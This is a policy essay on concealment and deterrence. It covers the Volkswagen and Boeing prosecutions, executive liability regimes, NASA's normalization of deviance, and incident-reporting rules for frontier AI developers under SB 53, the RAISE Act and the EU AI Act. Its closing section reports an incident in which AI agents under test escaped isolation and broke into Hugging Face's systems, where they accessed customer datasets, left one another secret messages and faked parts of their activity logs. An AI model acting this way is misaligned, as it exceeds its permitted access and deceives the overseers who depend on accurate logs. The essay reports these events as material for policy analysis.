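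| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | 2025, Germany | 2 years 7 months |
| Unnamed manager | Department head | 2025, Germany | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of development for the Volkswagen brand | 2025, Germany | 1 year 3 months, suspended |

The most senior of the four Braunschweig defendants, Neusser, received the lightest sentence. The department head received a longer one, although he was the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to American authorities, according to *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025). This might discourage engineers from confessing.

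The court held each defendant responsible only from the time he learned of the software. It put the total damage at €2.1 billion but did not hold all four equally responsible. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reported that Hadler's sentence related to more than 2 million cars and Jelden's to nearly 3 million. The judges gave Hadler a longer sentence than prosecutors had requested because they considered him central to the events.

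Winterkorn was to be tried with these four, but the court separated his case because of his health. His own trial began in September 2024 and soon stopped. Connor (2025) reported in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* that prosecutors alleged he knew about the software by May 2014. He denies any responsibility. The court has provisionally discontinued the case because he is unfit for trial, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*.

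The four convictions are under appeal, and other trials continue. One originally had eleven defendants, but prosecutors dropped the cases against eight of them in return for payments. The last large trial, against six former managers and employees, opened on November 24, 2026. Its hearings are scheduled until December 2028 (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*), 22 years after a supervisor told the engineers not to get caught.

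Volkswagen also sought money from its former executives. In a 2021 settlement, Winterkorn agreed to pay the company €11.2 million, less than the roughly €16 million he had earned in 2014. Insurers agreed to pay about €270 million. Some shareholders challenged the settlement in court.

### Cases against individuals at Boeing

Mark Forkner was the only person American prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX. They accused him of defrauding airlines by deceiving the FAA's training group about MCAS. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after less than two hours of deliberation.

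Boeing had by then accepted responsibility for a conspiracy involving Forkner and one of his colleagues. That can be consistent with the outcome of Forkner's trial, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and its admissions don't bind a jury that is judging an employee. Still, Boeing paid for a deception for which no individual had been convicted.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both crashes, lost his job in December 2019 and left with about $62 million in pay and benefits. In 2022 he agreed to pay $1 million to settle the SEC's allegation that he had misled investors after the crashes about the plane's safety. He neither admitted nor denied the allegation.

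Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, and the two sides agreed in 2021 to settle for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing.

### Why more senior people escape

Prosecutors usually have to prove what a particular person knew. An engineer who writes deceptive software knows about it, but an executive may have heard only a summary, perhaps only in conversation. If prosecutors had a 50% chance of proving that the engineer told a supervisor, and the same chance at each level above, they would have a 12.5% chance of proving that the news reached an executive three levels up.

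The presiding judge in Braunschweig said that Volkswagen's employees had divided the work of cheating within a very hierarchical system, and that not everyone else with a key role had been charged. He also accused some witnesses of deliberately giving false or vague testimony, partly because they had been involved themselves. His court would probably not have dropped some of the cases that ended in payments.

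A system that depends on proving knowledge will punish the people closest to the technology even when their superiors share the blame. But the executives who went unpunished may not have known about the deception. In Boeing's case, prosecutors concluded that senior managers had not facilitated it.

### Laws that reach executives

Several legal designs try to make executives liable without requiring a prosecutor to reconstruct what they knew.

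The American responsible-corporate-officer doctrine goes furthest in holding executives personally liable. Under food and drug law, executives who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation can be guilty of a misdemeanor even if they didn't know about it. They can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent it. The Supreme Court confirmed the doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975), a case about the president of a supermarket chain whose warehouse had rats. His fine was only $250. Two egg-company executives later received three-month jail sentences after a salmonella outbreak, although they said they hadn't known that their eggs were contaminated.

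Many people consider it unfair to jail someone for something they didn't know about, which is probably one reason the penalties for such offenses are low. The Clean Air Act also applies to responsible corporate officers, but most crimes under it still require knowledge.

Certification requires an executive to sign a statement that the company's information is accurate. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company must certify its financial reports, and a willfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. This gives executives a reason to ask questions before they sign. But prosecutors must prove that the signer knew the report was false. The first chief executive tried under this law, Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs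 had pleaded guilty to fraud.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires financial firms to record in advance which executive is responsible for what. If something goes wrong in an executive's area, regulators can punish that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament planned to make executives prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this before the rules took effect. In 2023 regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a failed computer migration, for which they had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

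Clawbacks take back bonuses that managers have already received. Since 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to recover excess incentive pay from executives after correcting their accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. Concealing a safety test may never lead to such a correction, so recovering bonuses in that case would require a clawback policy that also covers technical information.

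The earlier example shows how these measures work together. Suppose a clawback would take the manager's $1 million bonus even after they left, and the manager would pay $10 million to avoid a criminal conviction. Suppose also that a manager who gets the blame has a 20% chance of being convicted. The table shows the manager's expected loss with the original 60% chance of getting the blame, and with a rule that ensures the responsible person gets it.

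| Sanctions on the manager | 60% chance of blame | Certain blame |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | $270,000 | $450,000 |
| Dismissal and clawback | $450,000 | $750,000 |
| Dismissal, clawback and possible conviction | $810,000 | $1,350,000 |

Only the last combination costs more than the $1 million bonus. Recording who is responsible makes each existing punishment two-thirds more likely without adding a new one.

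### Facts hidden from the board

Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, and must not knowingly ignore warning signs. These obligations are called the duty to monitor, or the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case.

For a long time, shareholders almost never won such cases. But in 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for hearing about food safety. A Delaware court followed this reasoning in a 2021 case against Boeing's directors. The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, did not regularly discuss safety, and failed to treat the first crash as a warning.

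The duty gives directors a reason to create a reporting system but doesn't ensure the reports are true. If a board asks for monthly safety reports and a manager leaves out a bad test result, the directors have probably done enough to avoid liability. The manager in the example would still earn $730,000 on average by staying silent.

A board can make this harder by hearing from people who don't depend on that manager. Boeing's settlement with its shareholders required an ombudsperson for employees' concerns and another director with safety expertise. An engineer with direct access to the board could raise the chance that the problem is discovered while the manager still has a job to lose. In the example, if the chance of being discovered and blamed in time rose from 9% to 34%, dismissal alone would deter the manager.

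### Insurance and indemnity

Companies commonly promise to pay executives' legal costs and buy insurance against claims for which the executives are personally liable. Without this protection, capable people might refuse to become directors. But with it, the people who agree to a large settlement may pay none of it themselves, as happened with Boeing's directors. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion often applies only after a final court ruling, which gives executives another reason to settle.

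Polinsky and Shavell would allow insurance and indemnity as long as the company and its employees together pay for the full harm. A company that protects its managers then bears the cost if they take less care to avoid harm, so it has reason to offer only as much protection as is worth that cost. This argument fails when the company expects to pay less than it gains from the harmful conduct, because it then benefits if its managers don't fear personal liability.

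When a company buys liability insurance for its management board members, German law requires them to bear at least 10% of any loss themselves, up to a cap that must be at least one and a half times their fixed annual salary. But they can buy their own insurance for that part. American clawback rules forbid companies to reimburse executives for the pay they must return.

Nobody can insure against prison, but a company can pay a manager more to accept the risk. If the company in the example raised the manager's bonus from $1 million to $2 million, the manager would again expect to gain from concealment. The expected loss would be $1.65 million even if blame were certain and all three sanctions applied.

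### Scapegoats, paperwork and not knowing

Personal liability can lead a company to blame junior employees, especially if its own investigators choose what evidence prosecutors see first. The Braunschweig defendants called themselves scapegoats, and the car industry analyst Ferdinand Dudenhöffer agreed. Defendants have an obvious reason to say this, and the court found all four guilty, but guilty people can also take the blame for what others did.

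Large penalties can make honest companies too cautious, and fear of a wrongful conviction can do the same to honest managers. For example, a manager might ask ten colleagues to sign every test report, which would protect the manager more than the public.

Liability based on knowledge rewards executives for not finding out what their company is hiding, which is the most serious problem with using it to deter concealment. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact was true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

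In his post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, Armour asks why Volkswagen's managers, who presumably feared for their careers, might have failed to investigate warning signs. One possible answer is that not investigating was safer, because they could later deny having known about any cheating. An executive who investigates and finds cheating must either expose it, at great cost to the company, or become knowingly responsible for it.

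Rules that punish executives for failing to take reasonable steps reduce the advantage of staying uninformed, because executives can't defend themselves merely by saying that nobody told them. These rules work best when someone outside the executive's control records each warning and who received it. That record would also protect the engineer who gave the warning from taking the blame alone.

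## Organizational pressure and the gradual acceptance of rule-breaking

Fines, credit for confessing and prison sentences can affect a decision only if the people making it think about them. The strongest challenge to the economic theory of crime is that often nobody thinks about them. Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found evidence in only two that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits. The sociologist Diane Vaughan cites this result in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) against what she calls the "amoral calculator" model, which she says researchers have often assumed but seldom tested.

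The result is weaker than it looks, because public bodies don't earn profits and people who weigh their chances of getting caught have good reason not to write it down. But Vaughan offers another explanation of how organizations go wrong, the normalization of deviance, which she developed by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In this process, people come to accept departures from their own standards as ordinary.

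### How NASA came to accept the damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal had failed in one of its solid rocket boosters. The usual explanation is that NASA managers overrode their engineers and broke the rules on reporting safety concerns because they wanted to keep to the schedule.

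Vaughan told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that she was drawn to the case because she believed NASA had violated safety rules. But when she compared the managers' actions with NASA's written procedures, she found that the managers had complied. She concluded that the disaster resulted from a mistake rather than misconduct.

The mistake that led to the Challenger disaster took years to develop. Engineers had predicted that the shuttle's boosters would perform without problems, so when one came back damaged, they first treated the damage as an increased risk. They then found a cause peculiar to that flight, fixed it, and used tests and calculations to show that the boosters could tolerate such damage. After that, they officially classed it as an "Acceptable Risk" and recommended flying again. One fix added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, according to Columbia Magazine's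 *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

Each analysis then became the standard for judging the next incident, so the amount of damage engineers accepted gradually rose. Most flights had no damage, and the incidents seemed unrelated. A sudden increase in damage or an obvious pattern would have been a much clearer warning.

NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising frequent, economical flights, which made engineers and managers reluctant to stop for the long tests that might have explained the problem. Following every procedure also reassured them that their conclusions were sound. Senior officials reviewed those conclusions, but because the shuttle had 60 million parts, they relied on what each group told them about its own work. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's size and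 structure can hide information even when nobody intends to hide it.

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting because of the cold. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed the recommendation by telephone. The engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found errors in them. The company's managers then left the call, overruled their engineers and returned with a recommendation to launch. People at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all the earlier launches, using data the engineers had that night, and found a clear link.

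### Why this limits deterrence

Suppose a company must tell its regulator about any part that wears down by more than 1 millimeter. At each review, its engineers accept 20% more wear than at the last one. After five reviews they accept about 2.5 millimeters, although nobody ever decided to hide that much wear. The threat of a fine might have stopped them at the first review, when 1.2 millimeters was plainly too much. By the fifth, they may think they are following the rules. They would then see no chance of being punished, so a larger penalty would not deter them.

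Vaughan argues that normalization limits deterrence because people who see their conduct as normal expect it to bring benefits rather than harm. The NASA case shows how little a penalty might add, since everyone involved already had an overwhelming reason to avoid killing the astronauts.

Vaughan still supports punishment to hold people accountable and compensate victims. But if a company dismisses a manager and keeps the same goals and structure, the next manager will face the same pressures. After a second shuttle, Columbia, was lost in 2003, the official investigators concluded that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of the first accident. Vaughan adds that a fine can increase the financial pressure that led to the violation.

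Challenger is an imperfect model for concealment, however, because NASA's managers broke no rules and were not trying to hide the damage. People who conceal something know they are doing it, but they can still consider it normal, even if they realize it is illegal. Vaughan gives the example of executives who fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment. They knew they were breaking the law but saw themselves as following the customs of their industry.

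That kind of normalization should weaken deterrence much less. An executive who thinks price-fixing is illegal but ordinary may feel no guilt, yet can still fear prison. Penalties stop deterring people entirely only when they no longer notice that they are breaking a rule. How far penalties could have deterred employees at Volkswagen and Boeing therefore depends on how much those employees still noticed.

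### Volkswagen's impossible target

The new engine was central to Volkswagen's plan to sell diesels in America, but the statement of facts that the company agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice shows that engineers could not meet their target without cheating. James Liang, the engineer who later went to prison, gave the same reason for the cheating when he pleaded guilty, according to the department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty*.

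Audi already had cheating software that could recognize an emissions test, so the engineers did not have to invent it. In May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that the Audi function was pure "cycle-beating" and that they absolutely could not use it in that form on the American engine. A supervisor nevertheless authorized engineers to use a defeat device during development that year.

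Successive managers then allowed the device in successive engines. In October 2007, after a contentious meeting, a new head of engine development let the project continue, although he knew that the cars could pass the tests only by cheating. The second generation of the engine, launched in 2011, also had a defeat device. In April 2013 another manager approved the steering-wheel check that made the cheating more precise. Volkswagen was seeking approval for a third generation when the scheme collapsed in 2015. By then, four successive heads of the brand's engine development had known about the cheating.

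This history partly fits the idea of gradual acceptance, because each manager inherited an established practice. But the engineers still saw that it was wrong. They questioned it in 2006, and some raised concerns again before the 2013 change. Supervisors told them not to get caught and, later, to destroy a document. Employees who deleted files in 2015 did so to protect the company and themselves from legal consequences. These instructions and deletions show that the people involved knew they could be punished.

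Accounts of the scandal often add that engineers were afraid to report failure. This is plausible, and the German judge who convicted four of the managers described a very hierarchical system. But the statement of facts contains much stronger evidence that the target was impossible than that engineers were afraid. Engineers did take their objections to the head of engine development, who overruled them. If fear was decisive, it may have been the supervisors' fear of telling the board that a major project had failed, though this is an inference.

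Other explanations fit the record less well. The practice lasted about nine years and survived several changes of management, which counts against the claim by Winterkorn, the chief executive, that it was due to "the terrible mistakes of a few people". *Volkswagen's Emissions Evasion*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped, suggests "ethical fading", in which people focus so hard on other aspects of a decision that they lose sight of the moral ones. That may describe some of the engineers, but hardly those who objected. The same case notes that Volkswagen used an earlier device to switch off emissions controls in 1973 and later settled the charges for $120,000. It would be speculation to say that a habit formed then and lasted until 2006, and the payment was too small to show much about whether penalties deter.

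### Boeing's schedule and training goal

Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training for pilots discouraged its employees from being honest. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented this in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), using internal records and interviews with managers. Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need simulator training, more than two years before the FAA decided the matter.

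The goal affected the design and what Boeing told its regulator. In 2013 managers rejected an additional speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. At a meeting that June, employees planned to describe MCAS, the flight-control system later involved in both crashes, as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, emphasizing it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The meeting took place more than three years before Forkner, the chief technical pilot, noticed that MCAS could act at low speed.

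The schedule added to the pressure. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which the head of the program called an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 work hours from retesting the plane's electronics to save money. It later gave the MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, stock options for keeping to the schedule. In September 2016 it gave its technical pilots an award for their part in avoiding simulator training. When Forkner noticed the change to MCAS two months later, telling the FAA would have put that achievement at risk.

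People at Boeing calculated the commercial gains of avoiding simulator training. The company knew about the rebate it would owe Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulators, and Forkner boasted in 2017 that talking airlines out of simulator training had saved "a sick amount of $$$$". But the committee's findings on pilot training include no case of anyone comparing those gains with a fine. At Volkswagen, the first discussion of fines in the statement of facts took place in 2014, almost eight years after engineers began adapting the Audi software. Employees at both companies seem to have thought hard about the gain, G, and much less about the expected penalty, p × F.

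A less famous problem on the MAX looks more like gradual acceptance. The AOA Disagree alert was meant to warn pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, it worked only on planes with an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing knew this by August 2017 but planned to fix it only in 2020. Employees drafted a notice to airlines that Boeing never sent. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the fault, and employees at several levels had known about it. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety, which may have made it easier to keep delivering planes that did not match the approved design.

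At Boeing, as at NASA, information didn't reach the people who needed it. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. At least six internal documents later mentioned the test, yet Teal told the committee that when he approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016, he did not know about the test or that the system relied on a single sensor.

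The committee calls all this a "culture of concealment", an interpretation that probably covers too much. For example, on the day managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The committee itself found it unclear whether the two events were connected, though together they look like a coordinated deception. Prosecutors concluded that senior managers did not facilitate the deception of the FAA's training group, but those managers could still have set a goal that rewarded lying.

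### Where the two explanations differ

Calculated and gradual wrongdoing should leave different traces and respond to different remedies.

| | If people calculated | If they drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Higher penalties | Reduce concealment once managers hear of them | Change little unless targets, pay or reporting channels also change |
| Internal records | People avoid or destroy them early | People keep them openly until an outsider objects |
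| Best time to act | Whenever people are weighing the choice | Before they accept the first departure |

NASA's engineers documented their decisions thoroughly, which fits gradual drift. Volkswagen's supervisors were hiding the software long before regulators suspected anything, which fits deliberate calculation, or at least a clear awareness of wrongdoing. Boeing's records fit both explanations. Employees wrote openly about the alert and the simulator test, but Forkner's private messages show he knew the FAA had received false information.

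Successive managers at Volkswagen kept the device, but that doesn't show they had stopped seeing it as wrong. They may have calculated that coming clean would expose the cars already on the road.

Research on companies has the same problem. Studies consistently find more violations where competition or financial strain is greater, and many scholars have taken this as support for the calculating model. Vaughan objects that such studies don't observe anyone making a decision. Violations could rise because strain increases the gain from cheating, or because it leads people to accept small shortcuts that grow. The roadside emissions readings discussed earlier, in which carmakers fell short where compliance cost them most, have the same limitation.

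Simpson concluded from interviews in a 1992 study that managers mostly do not think in terms of deterrence. A steel company manager told her that "there are no purists in a survival mode", and that people give shortcuts names like "risk analysis" to make them seem legitimate. People who appear to have calculated the risks may therefore be justifying their decision afterwards.

Vignette surveys have found that penalties have some deterrent effect in some situations. But these surveys tell participants that the act is illegal and describe the likely consequences. A manager who has gradually come to accept rule-breaking lacks this information, so the surveys probably make penalties look more effective than they are in real workplaces. A better test would be to ask managers what penalties they think they face before telling them anything, and check whether those who expect larger penalties set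 different targets.

Weisburd and colleagues followed individual white-collar offenders for 126 months and found that prison had not deterred them from offending again. This is weak evidence about whether the threat of prison deters other people, which matters more for policy. Yeager thinks people should be surprised by how little scientific knowledge there is about deterring corporate crime.

### Whether owners will change the pressures

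Economists can accept that engineers gradually come to tolerate rule-breaking and still defend deterrence theory. Owners and boards choose the targets, bonuses and reporting channels. If a larger penalty makes concealment unprofitable, they have reason to relax a dangerous deadline or reward honest reports, and engineers don't need to know the penalty for this to work. This extends Polinsky and Shavell's argument that a company facing the right expected fine will want to control its employees.

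The reply is partly right, because the pressures at Boeing came from the company's own choices. It chose the training goal and gave out the awards, and in January 2020 it reversed course and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. But it did so after two crashes and a long grounding, so the reversal is evidence that leaders can change a goal, but not that the prospect of a fine would have led them to change it earlier.

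Changing the pressures can also take a larger penalty than deterring a single calculating offender. Suppose a company gains $100 million whenever its staff conceal a defect, and has a 20% chance of being caught. A penalty above $500 million makes concealment unprofitable. Now suppose the board can't observe the defect but can extend the deadline, at a cost of $20 million, which would lower the chance of concealment from 30% to 10%. Extending it is worthwhile for the company only if

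20% × (20% × F − $100 million) > $20 million,

which means that F must be above $1 billion.

The board also has to know how its deadline affects the staff. If it believes that extending the deadline would lower the chance of concealment by only 5 percentage points, the penalty must exceed $2.5 billion to make the extension worthwhile. No penalty will give the board a reason to extend the deadline if it believes that its staff would never conceal anything.

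Boards may well believe this, because information gets lost on its way down to employees and back up. The legal scholar Christopher Stone, whom Simpson quotes, argued that organizations tend to shield themselves from outside threats, especially legal ones. When a fine alarms the directors, an engineer may receive only a general instruction to follow the law, but still have an exact date for the deadline. Bad news also gets softened as it is passed up. If the chief engineer of the MAX did not know about the simulator test, the board was unlikely to learn of it from him.

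The economists' reply therefore works best for a company whose leaders expect a large penalty and hear regularly from the people under pressure. A large penalty can give owners a reason to look for gradual acceptance of rule-breaking, but they still have to find out where it is happening. If leaders don't hear from the people under pressure, making sure they do will probably achieve more than raising the penalty further.

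Vaughan proposes that regulators intervene directly in these internal arrangements. They could require top managers to set goals that match the available resources or, as Stone proposed, make better internal reporting part of a legal settlement. She also favors frequent visits by inspectors, because outsiders may notice what employees take for granted.

The outsider has to be independent, though. The FAA delegated some of its work on the MAX to Boeing employees called "authorized representatives". In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four authorized representatives knew about the "catastrophic" simulator test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

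## Disclosure duties and penalties for frontier AI developers today

Governments have only recently begun to require safety information from the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Union could not fine anyone for breaking its rules on such models until August 2026. These laws determine what regulators have a right to know, and so what an AI developer can conceal from them.

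The first serious test of California's law came in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into another company's systems. State officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

### What developers must disclose

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. Under the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

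- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it

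A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report require actual harm, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that after a late change, developers must report break-ins involving model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only if they result in injury or death. If thieves copied a company's most advanced model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft alone.

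The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, defines critical safety incidents the same way as California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report one. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that the 72 hours can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay reporting by leaving its investigation unfinished. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, so none of the three state laws covers an event outside it.

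The EU's AI Act applies earlier in a model's life. Companies must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

### The price of not disclosing

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
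|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| European Union, AI Act | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

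The European maximum fine (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) is the only one that rises with a company's turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a company that gives the AI Office misleading answers. This is stricter than European competition law, which punishes misleading answers much less than cartels.

SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A company with a powerful model but less than $500 million in revenue has the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if it doesn't. The law also doesn't specify whether hiding an incident for a year is one violation or many. If it is one, a large developer would pay at most $1 million, which is tiny for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

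Other proposals called for larger penalties. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. In September 2026, US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a federal penalty of $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million.

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported on California's rules that September. Such a law could override state rules, and California's SB 53 explicitly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it. California can also let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, if that standard is at least roughly as strict.

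None of the laws in the table makes executives personally liable for a company's failure to disclose. SB 53's penalty falls on the developer, and no executive has to certify that the company's reports are true. Executives may still be liable under older laws. The Florida Attorney General is trying to use the state's consumer protection law to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for alleged harm to ChatGPT's users.

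### How officials could discover concealment

The EU has the strongest investigative powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three, which escalate. The AI Office can demand documents and information, then evaluate a model, with access to it if necessary, and finally order the company to fix problems.

The EU's AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions, but it sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. They asked about safety as well as security and copyright. The office called each one a "Simple request for information", a title the lawyer Mätzler considers misleading (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for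 information*).

These powers would uncover different kinds of concealment. Evaluating a model could show that it is more capable than its developer claimed, but not that an earlier version escaped from a test six months ago, because that evidence would be in the company's logs and messages. The office could request those records, but would get them only if it knew roughly what to ask for and the company answered honestly.

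Outsiders can help the office decide what to investigate. It has opened separate channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on the models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. An independent scientific panel of 60 experts can also activate the Commission's investigative powers by issuing an alert about a model that poses a specific risk, according to The Next Web (2026).

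SB 53 gives California little power to check what developers report. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports from developers and the public, but the law doesn't let it inspect a company or test a model. A developer must describe how it uses outside experts to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't have to undergo an independent audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without such checks the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

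In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that partly address this. One sets out how independent organizations can verify that AI models comply with state law, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. The laws should make it easier to find a credible auditor, but a company with something to hide must also be required to let the auditor in.

Outsiders can already compare what companies promised with what they published. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). In September, the group alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

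Such checks can catch a missing document or a broken promise, but not a test result that never left the company. SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones.

### Who can safely speak up

Employees are the most likely source of information about an internal incident. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

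But the whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, but it mainly protects people who report violations of the law. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a dangerous incident may therefore have little protection if the company had no duty to disclose it.

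The law also offers whistleblowers no reward, although rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to expose healthcare fraud. New York's act has no whistleblower rules.

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. A manager who wants to keep a bad result from the board therefore risks an anonymous report from any covered employee who knows of it.

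*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports SB 53's basic approach, in which companies disclose evidence and the government checks it. But it concludes that California still needs to strengthen its model evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The events of that summer had made the lack of incident information obvious.

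### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet.

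Hugging Face itself had detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards.

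Because nobody had died or been injured, state law required OpenAI to report the incident only if it was the fourth kind of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the conditions for that kind in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that July. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, although nobody outside the company yet knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception arguably didn't apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking ability. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the incident had caused no injuries and limited financial harm.

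They also pointed out a circular problem. Reports are meant to inform the government whether a model was deceptive or the risk had increased, but a company may have to investigate thoroughly before anyone can say.

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

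Snow spoke before some of the most relevant evidence was public. In late August, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found in an independent report that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception stronger than it looked in July, though it doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had increased. The office still defended its position in September, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require reporting of every cybersecurity incident.

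The independent report also had large gaps, because OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. The investigators looked at only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they agreed not to study how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They learned a lot about what the models did but much less about what OpenAI knew and when, which a regulator would need to know to establish concealment.

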